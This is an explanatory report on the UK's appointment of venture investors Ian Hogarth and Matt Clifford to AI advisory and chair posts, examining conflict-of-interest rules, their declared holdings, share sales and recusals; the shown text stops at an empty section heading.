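# Technology investors as UK government AI advisers and taskforce chairs

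## The investors, the posts they held, and how a venture investor makes money

Since 2022, British governments have given several influential posts in science and artificial intelligence (AI) to working venture investors, who buy stakes in young private companies and hope to sell them years later for far more. Ian Hogarth chaired the government body that tests advanced AI models. Matt Clifford chaired a public agency that funds research while he wrote the national plan for AI and advised the Prime Minister on carrying it out. A government that wants to understand the AI industry needs people who know it from the inside, and many of those people own parts of it. The appointments therefore raise the questions of how much of the industry such an adviser may own and what the government should tell the public about those holdings.

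Ministers presented Hogarth's commercial ties as a qualification. The government praised his "strong commercial experience and connections across the AI sector" when it announced his appointment in June 2023, in the press release *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. It also stated, in a note at the end of the release, that he had agreed to sell personal holdings in companies building large AI models or safety tools for them.

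### Two careers

Hogarth founded Songkick, a start-up that told music fans about concerts, and later Plural, a venture capital fund that backs early-stage European companies. Since 2018 he has co-written the annual *State of AI* report, which surveys progress in the field. Between 2013 and 2021 he also invested his own money in more than 100 start-ups. He stayed in the business after taking public office. *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025), published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), lists him as a general partner at Plural, one of the people who run the fund and choose its investments, and records that he would continue his normal work there.

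Clifford studied at Cambridge and MIT, worked as a consultant at McKinsey, and co-founded Entrepreneur First (EF) in 2011. EF recruits people before they have a company, helps them find a co-founder and invests in what they build. According to Clifford's website, the companies built there are now worth over $16 billion, and EF's holding company raised money in 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 billion. According to ITPro's *Who is Matt Clifford?*, he stepped down as EF's chief executive in 2023 and stayed on as chair, but DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025) still listed him in February 2025 as chief executive of Entrepreneur First Operations Limited. Either one of these accounts is out of date or they refer to different companies in the group. He is now EF's non-executive chair and leads international affairs at Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models.

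### The posts

| Post | Holder | Dates | Who appointed him | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | Clifford | 15 August 2022 to 6 November 2026 | Kwasi Kwarteng, Business Secretary; reappointed September 2025 | £25,000–30,000 a year |
| Chair of the Foundation Model Taskforce, later the AI Safety Institute and AI Security Institute | Hogarth | 12 June 2023 to 9 December 2025 (end of last listed term) | Sunak government; further terms under Starmer | Unpaid |
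| Prime Minister's Representative for the AI Safety Summit | Clifford | 1 August to 2 November 2023 | Rishi Sunak, Prime Minister | None listed |
| Vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board, later the Institute's | Clifford | From September 2023 | Sunak government | None listed |
| Lead reviewer, AI Opportunities Action Plan | Clifford | 22 July to 3 September 2024 | Peter Kyle, Technology Secretary | Unpaid |
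| Prime Minister's AI Opportunities Adviser | Clifford | 13 January to end of July 2025 | Keir Starmer, Prime Minister | Unpaid |

Clifford's last two posts were direct ministerial appointments, which ministers make without the open competition required for regulated public appointments. Feryal Clark, then a junior minister at DSIT, confirmed this to Parliament for both the review (Clark (2024), in *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*) and the adviser's post (Clark (2025), in *Matt Clifford*). Clifford also says he led the design of the Taskforce before Hogarth chaired it, a job not included in DSIT's list of his appointments.

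Some of the end dates are not firm. Clifford's term as adviser formally ran until 12 January 2026, but TechMarketView's *AI adviser Matt Clifford steps down from government role* (2025) reported in June 2025 that he would leave at the end of July for family reasons. That December, Ian Murray, a DSIT minister, still listed him among the department's current appointments (Murray (2025), in *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*), and ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2026) still gave his title as adviser in January 2026. The register also lists him as vice-chair of the Institute's advisory board, which may be out of date too.

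It is unclear whether Hogarth stayed beyond his last listed term. An undated AI Security Institute page names him as chair and Jade Leung as both chief technology officer and Prime Minister's AI Advisor. Leung was to give up both jobs at the end of September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), so the page probably dates from before then.

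Clifford's dates at ARIA are better documented. His second term was due to run to August 2030. Jones (2026), in *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, reported that he resigned on 7 September 2026 and agreed to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor.

### Testing, advising and spending

How an investor's holdings matter depends on what the public body does. The Taskforce began with £100 million and a brief to research the risks of foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. By September 2023 it had been renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce and had the more definite job of evaluating companies' models from inside government. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) wrote that this was to avoid companies "marking their own homework". Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had promised it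 deep access to their systems. It became the AI Safety Institute after the Bletchley Park summit that November, and announced in its third progress report, in February 2024, that it had begun testing advanced systems before their release. In February 2025 it became the AI Security Institute (AISI). Kyle (2025) told the Commons science committee in a letter that the new name better fitted work on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud.

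In one recent evaluation, the AI Security Institute measured the hacking skills of leading models and found that two openly available ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Such findings can help or hurt a company's reputation, and staff who test a model before release learn things about it that the market does not know. A chair who owned shares in a tested company could therefore gain from influence or from information. Formally, however, he would not have had full control over the Taskforce's money. The Taskforce sat inside DSIT, under ordinary Treasury controls, and the Permanent Secretary, the department's most senior civil servant, answered for its spending. This arrangement is somewhat at odds with the government's promise in June 2023 of "delegated authority" and decisions "at pace".

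The AI Opportunities Action Plan, published in January 2025, made 50 recommendations, including faster access to power for data centres and a National Data Library. Matt Clifford, who wrote it, could only advise, but the government undertook to carry out all 50 when it published the plan. *Appointment of Matt Clifford CBE as the AI Opportunities Adviser* describes his next job as advising ministers on putting the plan into effect, including on policies to grow the British AI sector. He awarded no contracts and tested no models. But if ministers take advice of this kind, it can raise the value of the whole industry, which benefits someone with small stakes in many AI companies even if no decision names any of them.

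The government created ARIA to fund research with a high risk of failure and a large possible payoff, on the model of DARPA, the American defence research agency. It started with £800 million, according to a letter from the then Business Secretary to MPs (Shapps (2023), in *Legal establishment of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency*), and Clifford now describes it as a £1.4 billion agency. By the time of its *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026), ARIA had committed over £500 million to its programmes, which support more than 200 research teams, some of them in start-ups. One project, the £50 million Scaling Inference Lab, is a testbed where start-ups can demonstrate new AI hardware. Specialists called Programme Directors design and run the programmes, while the board agrees the strategy and the appetite for risk. The chair does not choose individual projects, but he appoints most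 of the executives who sit on the board, which gives him a good deal of influence over how the agency is run.

Two changes in 2026 make the names confusing. In July the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT (Stanciuc, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister*), and by September the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade had taken over sponsorship of ARIA. Burnham also launched an "AI Taskforce" under Lord Vallance (Cabinet Office, 2026, *AI to power change at the heart of government*). It is a different body from the Taskforce that Hogarth chaired.

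### Four ways to hold a stake

A venture fund pools money from pension funds, wealthy individuals and other institutions. The general partners choose which start-ups to invest in and sell the fund's shares some years later, when a bigger company buys the start-up or it lists on a stock exchange. They usually take a yearly fee for running the fund and, once the investors have their money back, a share of the profit, commonly a fifth. Until a sale, any gain exists only on paper, because a start-up's value is estimated mostly from what the latest buyers paid for its shares.

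A person can profit from a start-up by owning shares in it directly, co-owning a firm that has shares, running a fund that has shares, or investing in a fund that somebody else runs. DSIT's 2025 register for Clifford lists about forty direct investments, four more held through a partnership called EF3 Holdings LLP, and six private funds. Hogarth helps to run a fund called Plural.

Suppose a start-up's value rises from £20 million to £120 million, and one investor has a stake in it by every route. The numbers are invented and ignore tax, fees and any new shares the start-up issues.

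| How he holds the stake | What he has | His part of the £100 million rise | Who decides on a sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in his own name | 1% of the start-up | £1,000,000 | He does |
| Shares through a firm he co-owns | 40% of a firm that owns 5% | £2,000,000 | The firm's owners, himself included |
| A general partner's share of profits | An equal share, with three partners, of a fifth of the profit of a fund that owns 10% | £500,000 | The general partners, himself included |
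| A passive stake in someone else's fund | 1% of the money in another fund that owns 10% | £80,000 | The other fund's managers |

Each fund owns a tenth of the start-up and so gains £10 million. In the fund he helps to run, the four general partners keep a fifth of that, £2 million, and split it equally, so he receives £500,000. In the other fund, the managers also take a fifth, which leaves £8 million for the investors. He put in 1% of the money, so he receives £80,000. Both figures assume that each fund's other companies broke even. If they had lost £10 million in each fund, neither fund would have a profit to share and he would gain nothing from either.

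A department needs to know both the size of the gain and what he can do about it, which differs by route. Shares in his own name are the simplest, because he can end the interest by selling them. Even so, a sale can take months, since start-up shares seldom trade on an exchange and the company often has a right to approve the buyer. With the co-owned firm, he can vote for a sale, but his fellow owners may refuse. If he steps out of the decision and the firm keeps its shares, he still gets 40% of the gain.

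General partners have the most control and find it hardest to give up their financial interest. Hogarth held this kind of position at Plural. A general partner can stop taking part in decisions about AI companies, but he normally keeps his share of the fund's profits, including any from those companies, unless the partners rewrite their agreement.

A passive investor in a fund cannot tell its managers to sell a start-up, and he may not know that the fund owns it. He can try to sell his share of the whole fund, usually with the managers' consent, but not his share of a single company. DSIT took this into account for both Clifford and Hogarth, and set apart stakes in which they were passive minority investors. Whether an investor is passive depends on his position, so the same fund can give a general partner control and an outside investor none. One of the six funds on Clifford's list, Plural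 Platform, shares its name with Hogarth's firm.

### Actual, potential and perceived conflicts

When DSIT appointed Hogarth, it accepted a duty to deal with any "actual, potential or perceived" interests that might conflict with his public work. DSIT repeated the phrase in a letter to a parliamentary committee and also mentioned a detailed review of his "direct and indirect holdings", so officials were looking beyond the shares in his own name.

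A conflict of interest can be actual, potential or perceived. Suppose the chair of a testing body owns shares in a company that sells testing software. If the company bids for a contract with the body and he helps choose the winner, the conflict is actual, because his decision could affect his own money. If the company has not bid but the body expects to buy such software next year, the conflict is potential, and there is still time to sell the shares or arrange for someone else to decide. Now suppose he sold all his shares before taking the post, and the company, which his old business partner runs, wins the contract in a contest he had no part in. He gains nothing, but the conflict is perceived because a fair-minded outsider could still wonder whether the connection affected the result.

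None of these is misconduct in itself. The chair with the actual conflict may behave impeccably, telling the department about his shares and leaving the room when the bids come up. Officials often decide whether the public learns of the shares, so an adviser who declared everything he owns to the department in confidence can look secretive later because they published only part of it.

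## The British rules: declare, agree conditions, step aside

Cabinet Office guidance to other departments and the letter of appointment set out what a direct ministerial appointee must declare, sell or make public. No Act of Parliament lists these duties. Hogarth and Clifford both served under these arrangements. The Cabinet Office has revised the guidance several times since Hogarth took up his post in June 2023, so the rules were slightly different when each man started.

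### Where a direct appointee stands

The Cabinet Office's *Guidance on Making Direct Ministerial Appointments* (2026) describes five groups of people who work in central government: ministers; civil servants, who serve whichever party is in power; special advisers, who give ministers political help; public appointees, such as the chairs of public bodies; and direct ministerial appointees. Direct appointees hold public office, as public appointees do. The Commissioner for Public Appointments regulates many public appointments but has no say in direct ones. The minister may have a single person in mind from the start, though the Cabinet Office recommends that officials look for several candidates.

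Civil servants and special advisers have a firmer legal position than direct appointees. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires the government to choose civil servants on merit after a fair and open competition. *Ministerial involvement in Civil Service recruitment* (2024), a letter from the Civil Service Commission, explains this rule to new ministers. Special advisers need no competition, but the Act makes a code of conduct part of both groups' terms of service. It has no similar provision for direct appointees.

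| Role | Who chooses | Who receives the declaration | Which code applies | What the government must publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct ministerial appointee | A minister, after consulting Number 10 | The department, with an assessment by the Permanent Secretary | Relevant parts of the board members' code, through the letter of appointment | The post, its terms of reference, length and any pay; interests only if the department decides to |
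| Regulated public appointee on a board | A minister, generally after an open competition | The public body | The board members' code | Interests, every year |
| Special adviser | A minister, with no formal recruitment | The Permanent Secretary | The special advisers' code | Relevant interests, every year |
| Civil servant | The department, on merit after an open competition, with some exceptions | Usually the line manager | The Civil Service Code | Nothing for most; outside jobs for senior staff; relevant interests for those on the department's board |

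*Managing conflicts of interest* (2024), a report by Parliament's spending auditor, the National Audit Office, compares the declaration rules for MPs, peers, ministers, non-executive directors, special advisers and civil servants. Special advisers, for example, must declare relevant shareholdings above £5,000, and civil servants must declare shares of any value if their official position might let them raise that value. The report leaves out direct ministerial appointees. Their duty is at least as wide, because the Cabinet Office's model letter says they should in general declare all financial interests.

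But the public may see much less of what a direct appointee declares. The government publishes special advisers' relevant interests each year, and the Cabinet Office (2026) published the latest list for its own advisers in July. No such timetable exists for direct appointees.

Direct appointees may advise ministers, champion a cause or carry out a review, but they cannot hold executive authority. Their sponsor, a senior civil servant, keeps formal responsibility for any budget. Posts should usually last less than 18 months, though a minister may extend one by up to 18 more. Hogarth's listed terms added up to almost 30 months, which is within the present limit.

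### From the form to the letter

An invented case shows how the procedure works today. The Health Secretary wants a venture investor to advise him for a year on AI in hospitals. The investor owns 2% of a start-up whose software reads X-rays, and she has money in two funds that other people run.

Officials first advise the minister on whether a direct appointment suits the job better than an open competition or a paid contract, and on the risks it would bring. They also assign the post to one of two tiers. Tier 1 is for riskier posts, such as those in a controversial policy area or unusually close to ministers' decisions. This post would probably be in Tier 1, as would Clifford's job as the Prime Minister's adviser, although the Cabinet Office had not yet introduced the tiers when he took it.

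The investor then fills in a declaration of interests, and officials search for public information about her. For a Tier 1 post, a senior civil servant also interviews her about possible conflicts and records the outcome. Here the interviewer would soon ask about the X-ray company, which might sell to the hospitals she is to advise on, and about the two funds, whose investments she may not fully know. The Permanent Secretary sends an assessment of the risks and any mitigations to the Secretary of State, who makes the final decision.

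The department and the appointee can negotiate mitigations, since the guidance sets no threshold above which an appointee must sell. The department might ask the investor to sell her shares in the X-ray company, or to make no new health investments during the year. She might reply that she cannot find a buyer and offer to stay out of any discussion of scanning software instead. Her letter of appointment commits her to whatever they agree. Under the model letter, she must in any case withdraw from "the discussion or determination of any matters" in which she has a financial interest.

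Recusal suits narrow decisions. The investor can leave the room during discussions of scanning software and still be useful on appointment booking or staff rotas. It works badly for someone with investments across the field. An adviser on AI policy who held stakes in forty AI companies, and stepped aside from every matter that could affect their value, would have very little left to advise on. A department that wants such a person has to require them to sell a large part of their holdings or accept that some of their advice will affect their own investments.

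Once in post, the investor must tell the department before taking up another job or business role. Clifford's two direct appointments came under an earlier internal Cabinet Office note, *Making Direct Ministerial Appointments* (June 2024). It also told departments to ask appointees for an updated declaration every year. The current guidance no longer requires this annual update, though appointees must still declare new interests as they arise, and departments should review all their direct appointments from time to time.

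The 2024 note was also stricter in that it barred an appointment unless a senior official was content that the appointee's outside interests created no actual conflict. Now the minister should be comfortable that any conflicts "can be managed appropriately". The difference may be small in practice, because officials can often remove an actual conflict with a sale or a recusal. Even so, the Cabinet Office has replaced an express ban with a judgement made by the minister who wants the appointment.

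### A code written for boards

When Hogarth took his post, the Cabinet Office's *Direct appointments* (2022) required direct appointees to follow the department's *Code of Conduct for Board Members of Public Bodies June 2019* (2019), as the present guidance does. The Cabinet Office wrote the Code for non-executive board members, outsiders who oversee a public body without managing it. Under the Code, a member must "declare publicly, usually in the body's register of interests", any private interest that may conflict with the job or appear to. The duty also covers non-financial interests and the interests of close family. Members are responsible for keeping their entries accurate and up to date.

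A lone adviser has no board register in which to declare interests, so the Cabinet Office's model letter for advisers drops the requirement to declare them publicly. Instead, the adviser must declare interests to the department, which "will determine whether any interests should be published".

DSIT first published Clifford's and Hogarth's interests in October 2024. It cited the Code for both, but described only a duty to declare, without the word "publicly". In the same month it published its *Register of interests for the Departmental Board in 2024/25* (2024), which covers the non-executive directors on its own board. For them DSIT cited the government's accounting manual and corporate governance code, rather than the board members' code it cited for its advisers. The National Audit Office found similar inconsistencies between the rules for other groups, and wrote that it could not clearly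 explain all of them.

The Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards, whom the Prime Minister appoints, reads each minister's declaration and decides which interests are relevant enough to publish. For a direct appointee, the department that brought them in makes that decision alone. If the department wishes to withhold details of the appointment itself, such as the holder's name, the Permanent Secretary must approve and the Cabinet Office's ethics team must agree. The guidance requires no such approval for leaving interests unpublished and sets no deadline for publishing them. The Permanent Secretary's office keeps the declared information and, according to the model letter, may have to release it under the Freedom of Information Act.

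The Code is not a statute, and it applies to a lone adviser only because the letter of appointment brings in those parts that "could reasonably be applied". In the model letter, the department denies creating a contract of employment or a contract for services. The adviser holds an office on certain conditions, and the main penalty for breaking them is losing it. That is a mild penalty for an unpaid adviser with a business to go back to, although a public dismissal would harm his or her reputation. The minister can end the appointment at any time anyway, even if the adviser has done nothing wrong.

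Some law applies whatever the letter contains. An adviser who trades shares using official information may commit insider dealing, but that offence mostly covers publicly traded shares and would rarely apply to a deal in a private start-up. According to a footnote in the Code, the recusal rules come from the common law, which judges have built up case by case. A court can overturn a public decision under the common law if the person who made it had a financial stake in it. But an adviser makes no decisions, so a challenger would probably have to show that the adviser's interest had tainted the minister's decision.

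In the United States, a part-time adviser usually serves as a special government employee, someone the government expects to work no more than 130 days in a year. Section 208 of title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime for such an employee to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that would directly and predictably affect his or her own finances. The interests of a spouse, a minor child or a general partner count as the employee's own. A wilful breach can bring up to five years in prison. The appointing official may waive the ban in advance, after full disclosure, on finding that the interest is too small to be likely to affect the employee's work. The public may ask for a copy of the waiver, which shows who allowed the conflict and why. In 2025 the White House gave waivers to David Sacks, a venture investor who was advising it on AI and cryptocurrency. However,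 most special government employees file their financial disclosures in confidence, and the ban does not cover broad policy that affects a large and varied group of people. A British letter can cover broad policy if the department asks for that, but the government can enforce it only by ending the appointment, and the public sees the conditions only if the department releases them.

### What the auditors and standards bodies found

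The National Audit Office studied six public bodies in depth in 2024, not including DSIT, and surveyed 35. It did not search for undeclared interests, so its figures cover how departments manage conflicts but not how often people hid them. The figures also concern staff more than outside advisers, but the weaknesses the auditors found would matter for both.

The biggest gap was in follow-up after a conflict had been declared. Among departments and executive agencies, 96% reported that they agreed mitigations when needed and 82% that they recorded them centrally, but only 18% checked whether people kept to them. None of the six bodies could show that it routinely tested whether its staff's declarations were complete. Most relied on the honesty of the person making the declaration, which may work well with honest people but gives them little protection if someone later accuses them of hiding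 something. The auditors also found a mitigation that had created a new conflict, which a second reader might have spotted.

Seven of the 16 ministerial departments in the survey kept information about ministers' interests within the private office, the small staff around a minister or Permanent Secretary. Only five shared it with the policy teams concerned. An official running a meeting may therefore not know that someone attending has promised to stay out of the subject. The auditors also found "little to no established process" for considering the interests of senior staff who sit outside a project team but can still influence its work. An outside adviser to the Prime Minister is in much the same position, because they can comment on many projects without belonging to any of them.

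The auditors judged the system for ministers to be well established, though it had faults. At the time, the government was supposed to publish ministers' interests twice a year, but no list appeared between December 2023 and November 2024. For officials, the auditors recommended a clear minimum standard, annual declarations from all staff, and internal audits of whether departments had put mitigations into effect. They also cited a central online register as good practice. When an MP asked whether the government would introduce such registers for all public bodies, Gould (2024) replied for the Cabinet Office in *Public Bodies* that it would consider the auditors' recommendations carefully.

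Complaints about direct appointments go back to at least November 2021, when the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which then advised the Prime Minister on ethics, published *Upholding Standards in Public Life*. The report accepted that ministers might reasonably choose the head of a short policy review without regulation. But it objected that nobody outside government knew how many unregulated appointees there were or what they did. It called it "impossible to ascertain the influence unregulated appointees have over public policy", and asked departments to publish a list of all appointments, regulated or not.

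MPs reached a similar view after the collapse of Greensill Capital, a finance company whose founder, Lex Greensill, had earlier worked inside government. *Propriety of Governance in Light of Greensill* (2022), from the Commons committee that oversees the civil service (PACAC), criticised a class of appointments that ministers appeared to make entirely at their own discretion. The MPs wanted the government to send each appointee's letter of engagement to the chair of the relevant select committee, which would have let Parliament see an adviser's conditions even where the public could not.

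### What had changed by late 2026

The government gave part of its answer in July 2023, a month after Hogarth's appointment. According to the Committee on Standards in Public Life's *Upholding Standards in Public Life, November 2021* (2023), a summary of the government's response, departments would have to publish a yearly list of their direct ministerial appointments, and the terms of reference would go online. The Institute for Government, in *Public appointments in 2023* (2023), welcomed this but noted that the promise did not cover every unregulated post. The Institute also wanted nearly all ministerial appointments to be regulated, but most direct appointments still were not.

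The next big changes came in October 2025, when the Cabinet Office replaced its internal note with public guidance. The guidance introduced the two tiers and the model letter, and moved the formal declaration to before the minister's final decision. Under the 2024 note, officials were to consider possible conflicts before the minister confirmed the choice, but the appointee made the formal declaration only afterwards, when discovering a serious problem would have been more awkward for ministers and officials. The Ethics and Integrity Commission took over from the Committee on Standards in Public Life the same month, according to a notice beside a post by Burgess on the Committee's old blog.

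A central web page for announcing direct appointments opened in December 2025, according to the Cabinet Office minister Thomas-Symonds (2026), in *Ministers*. Asked in Parliament in March 2026 whether departments had a deadline for adding appointments, Thomas-Symonds (2026), in *Government Departments*, answered that each department was responsible for publishing the information. Thomas-Symonds (2026), in *Public Appointments*, gave the same answer two months later when asked how many serving appointees were missing from the page. Readers therefore cannot conclude from a name's absence that the person holds no such post.

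The Cabinet Office tightened several rules in June 2026. Departments must now put all direct appointments on the central page, apart from approved exemptions. Any required security vetting must finish before the department confirms or announces the appointment. The January version of the *Guidance on Making Direct Ministerial Appointments* allowed vetting after the appointment, as long as it came before the first day of work. The Cabinet Office added that direct appointments should generally be "non-recurring".

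These changes made it easier to find out who the advisers are and what ministers have asked them to do, but did much less to show what the advisers own. Departments still choose whether to publish interests. The guidance does not tell them to publish mitigations or to record when an adviser steps aside, so readers of a published list of shares cannot tell whether the adviser did so. Transparency International UK, an anti-corruption group, judged in *Late recusals* that recusals had not worked in an appointment at the football regulator, and asked the government to publish notes of ministers' recusals alongside their interests.

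### The case for a quick choice

The government's main argument for direct appointments is flexibility. The Cabinet Office's *Direct Ministerial Appointments* (2022) describes them as short and very specific jobs for which a minister often has only a few suitable people in mind, or just one. A competition for such a job could take a long time and end with the same person. The Institute for Government wants more regulation but accepts that the regulated system is slow. The government aimed to announce a successful candidate within three months of the application deadline. Clifford's review of AI policy lasted only 43 days, so choosing a reviewer by the regulated route could have taken twice as long as the review.

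The argument is weaker for longer posts. Clifford's term as the Prime Minister's adviser was to last a year, and Hogarth chaired a body that the government meant to keep, so his post does not fit easily with the newer idea of a non-recurring job. The Institute thinks ministers would also give up little by accepting regulation, because it requires only an open and fair process and a candidate good enough for the post. The Cabinet Office now tells departments not to use a direct appointment merely to fill a post quickly or to avoid a more open process that would suit the job better.

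The need to choose an adviser quickly is no reason to delay publishing the adviser's interests, because a minister could make the choice one week and the department could publish the interests the next. Privacy is a better reason for holding something back. Declarations contain personal and sensitive information, and the National Audit Office thought public bodies were right to consider who needs to see it. That might justify leaving out a relative's name, but it is a poor reason to leave out shares in an AI company. The National Audit Office also found that the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Culture, Media and Sport had voluntarily published all of their interests, although the rules required only the relevant ones.

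## Hogarth and the Taskforce from 2023: what he sold and what he kept

DSIT first published details of Hogarth's individual holdings in October 2024, sixteen months after he became chair of the Taskforce. He had sold his shares in Anthropic and three other companies under fairly strict conditions, at prices meant to deny him any profit from events after his appointment. He remained a general partner at Plural, and DSIT did not name all of his holdings.

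### The promise of June 2023

The government announced Hogarth's appointment on 18 June 2023 in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. The sales it promised in the notes covered only his "personal holdings" in companies that build models or make safety tools, not anything Plural owned. The government named no companies and set no date for the sales. Three months later he had not finished selling. A reader could easily have concluded that he would sell everything before he began, because the government wrote that the mitigations would apply "from the start of his role".

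Tech Monitor, a trade publication, reported that month that Hogarth had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups through Plural. He probably made many of these investments personally rather than through Plural.

Ministers also said in the press release that AI companies had committed to give the Taskforce early or priority access to their models, and cited Anthropic's chatbot Claude as an example of the technology. Hogarth's Anthropic shares were therefore at least a potential conflict of interest from his first day.

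### Five companies

In the register, DSIT named four companies in which Hogarth's investments fell directly within the Taskforce's scope. It also named Faculty, which it judged out of scope.

| Company | What it did | DSIT's view | What Hogarth did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Built the Claude models | In scope | Sold |
| Conjecture | Researched ways to keep powerful AI systems under human control | In scope | Sold |
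| Lakera | Made software that protects AI applications from malicious instructions | In scope | Sold |
| Stability AI | Built Stable Diffusion, which generates images | In scope | Kept the shares, but arranged to make no personal gain |
| Faculty | Built and installed AI systems for clients | Out of scope | Sold |

DSIT did not explain how it classified each company. Going by the promise of June 2023, Anthropic and Stability AI were in scope because they built foundation models, and Lakera because it sold a safety tool for them. Conjecture is a little harder to classify because it was mainly a research company, but its research was close to the Taskforce's subject.

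DSIT gave no reason for the Faculty sale either. Democracy for Sale's *Starmer’s top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt* describes Faculty as the AI firm that Dominic Cummings hired for the Vote Leave campaign. Faculty later did much work for government departments. It mostly applied AI for its clients, which may be why DSIT put it outside the line. But the Taskforce's brief in 2023 was wider than the Institute's later brief. According to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), the transcript of a September hearing, Hogarth expected the researchers he was hiring to help apply AI to public services as well as test it for dangers. A company that sold AI to government had an obvious interest in that work. If he had kept the shares, he would also have had to step aside whenever Faculty bid for the Taskforce's work.

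Stability AI is the only in-scope company whose shares Hogarth did not sell. DSIT wrote that he had "made arrangements" to receive no personal financial gain from them, but did not describe those arrangements. He might, for example, have promised any proceeds to charity or signed away his right to them. Either way, he could have formally remained a shareholder, perhaps with a vote and the information that companies send their investors.

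The shares may simply have become hard to sell. Bloomberg Law's *Stability AI Is No Longer Controlled by Former CEO Mostaque* (2024) reports that the company raised $101 million in 2022 but no larger round in the following months. Its chief executive left in March 2024 after staff departures and several lawsuits. DSIT had set the price for Hogarth's sales at the shares' June 2023 value, which few buyers would have wanted to pay.

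### A price fixed in June 2023

An appointee who still holds shares while looking for a buyer can sell them for more if his work in office raises their value. DSIT dealt with this by basing the price of Hogarth's shares on their value in June 2023, when he became chair, rather than on the day of the sale. It used a version of this rule for Clifford in 2025.

Suppose an appointee owns 1,000 shares in a start-up and needs nine months to find a buyer. The numbers are invented and ignore tax.

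| Date | Price of one share | Value of the holding |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023, when he takes the post | £100 | £100,000 |
| March 2024, when he sells | £160 | £160,000 |
| March 2026, two years later | £900 | £900,000 |

He receives £100,000 for shares worth £160,000, so the pricing rule costs him £60,000. By March 2026 the buyer has gained £800,000, and the seller would have missed £740,000 of that even if he had sold at the full market price. In a fast-growing company, most of the seller's loss comes from giving up the shares rather than from the low price.

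The rule does not affect profits made before the appointment, because it is meant to remove any reason to use the public post to push up the share price. If he had bought the shares for £5 each some years earlier, he would still leave with a £95,000 profit.

A fall in the share price causes more trouble. If the shares were worth only £40 each in March 2024, selling at the June 2023 price would give Hogarth £100,000 for a holding worth £40,000, and he would escape a loss that the other shareholders had to bear. He would struggle to find a buyer at that price unless someone wanted to do him a favour. DSIT did not publish what would happen in that case.

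Anthropic's value rose far more steeply than the invented start-up's. Investors reportedly valued Anthropic at about $4.1 billion in May 2023, a month before Hogarth's appointment, and at $380 billion in a funding round in February 2026. If Anthropic had issued no new shares in between, a $10,000 stake would have grown to about $927,000. But it issued many new shares to raise money. If that reduced the earlier shareholders' part of the company by 40%, which is only a guess, the stake would have grown to about $556,000.

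DSIT did not publish how many shares Hogarth had in any of these companies, when he sold them or who bought them, so outsiders cannot work out what he gave up. He evidently expected it to be a lot, since he told the Lords committee that the sales had been "reasonably expensive" and that there was "some definite lunacy" in taking an unpaid job and then selling valuable positions. When a peer asked at the same hearing whether AI was overhyped or underhyped, he chose underhyped, so by his own forecast he was selling too early.

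The buyer's identity matters because, under the rule, the buyer gets the gain. Anyone who bought Anthropic shares in 2024 at the June 2023 price got a bargain. If the buyer were a relative or business partner of the seller, the gain would go to someone close to the seller and the rule would have achieved much less. Nothing suggests that this happened. Other shareholders may well have bought the shares, since start-ups often give them the first chance to buy. But DSIT could have settled the question by stating that the buyers had no connection with Hogarth, without naming them or the price.

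### What he kept

Hogarth kept his job at Plural and several company posts. He chaired Phasecraft, which develops software for quantum computers, and was a director of Proxima Fusion, Oriole Networks, Unitary, Hadash Limited and Plural's British management company. Proxima Fusion aims to build fusion power stations and has little to do with testing AI. Oriole Networks and Unitary are closer to the subject. Oriole develops optical links between the chips in AI data centres, and Unitary has used AI to screen online images and video for harmful content. DSIT listed all of these companies under a heading that covers both directorships and shareholdings, so it is unclear which ones he owned shares in.

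DSIT did not name Hogarth's remaining investments. It wrote that he had declared "a number of financial interests" that it did not consider related to the Institute's work, and that it had therefore set no conditions on them. It took the same view of investments made by his spouse, whom it listed as chief executive of Supercritical, a carbon-removal start-up. Hogarth's list could be long, since he had backed more than 100 companies by 2021, though many start-ups fail and he may have sold others. In Clifford's case, DSIT named about forty companies.

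Hogarth declared these holdings, and the department decided to leave them out. But outsiders cannot judge whether DSIT set the scope sensibly without seeing what it excluded.

At Plural, Hogarth agreed to stay out of decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the Institute's scope. The condition also commits him to "recuse himself" from any direct economic interest in such companies, which is poorly drafted because recusal applies to decisions rather than shareholdings. This probably means that he would take none of Plural's profits from them. That would be a real concession, since the general partner in the earlier invented example would have to give up all of his £500,000.

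The condition has an exception for funds in which DSIT deems him a "minority passive investor". If he had money in somebody else's fund, and that fund bought Anthropic shares, he could keep his part of any gain. The exception is reasonable in that he would not control the fund's investments. But he could still profit from shares he might well know about, because fund managers usually tell their investors what they own. The exception seems unlikely to cover Plural itself, which he helps to run, but DSIT did not spell this out.

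Hogarth agreed to take no part in procurement decisions about companies in which he had a financial interest. DSIT wrote "None declared" under the procurements heading in his register. The published recusal covered only procurement, so he could have helped to choose which company's model to test first, or how to describe the results, without breaching it. The sales were supposed to make a wider recusal unnecessary, but he was still completing them in September 2023, after Anthropic had promised the Taskforce deep access to its systems. Until the sales were complete, the fixed price was the main published safeguard, although the full agreement may have contained others.

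He also agreed not to share non-public information from his work as chair with his outside interests. Such a promise is hard to check, and keeping it would not prevent the information from affecting his own judgment as an investor. For example, if he learned from a test that next year's models would write software far better than this year's, he could keep that from his partners and still think less of a small software company seeking money from Plural. If the company were out of scope, he would be free to vote on the investment.

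### Whether the scope fits the Institute's work

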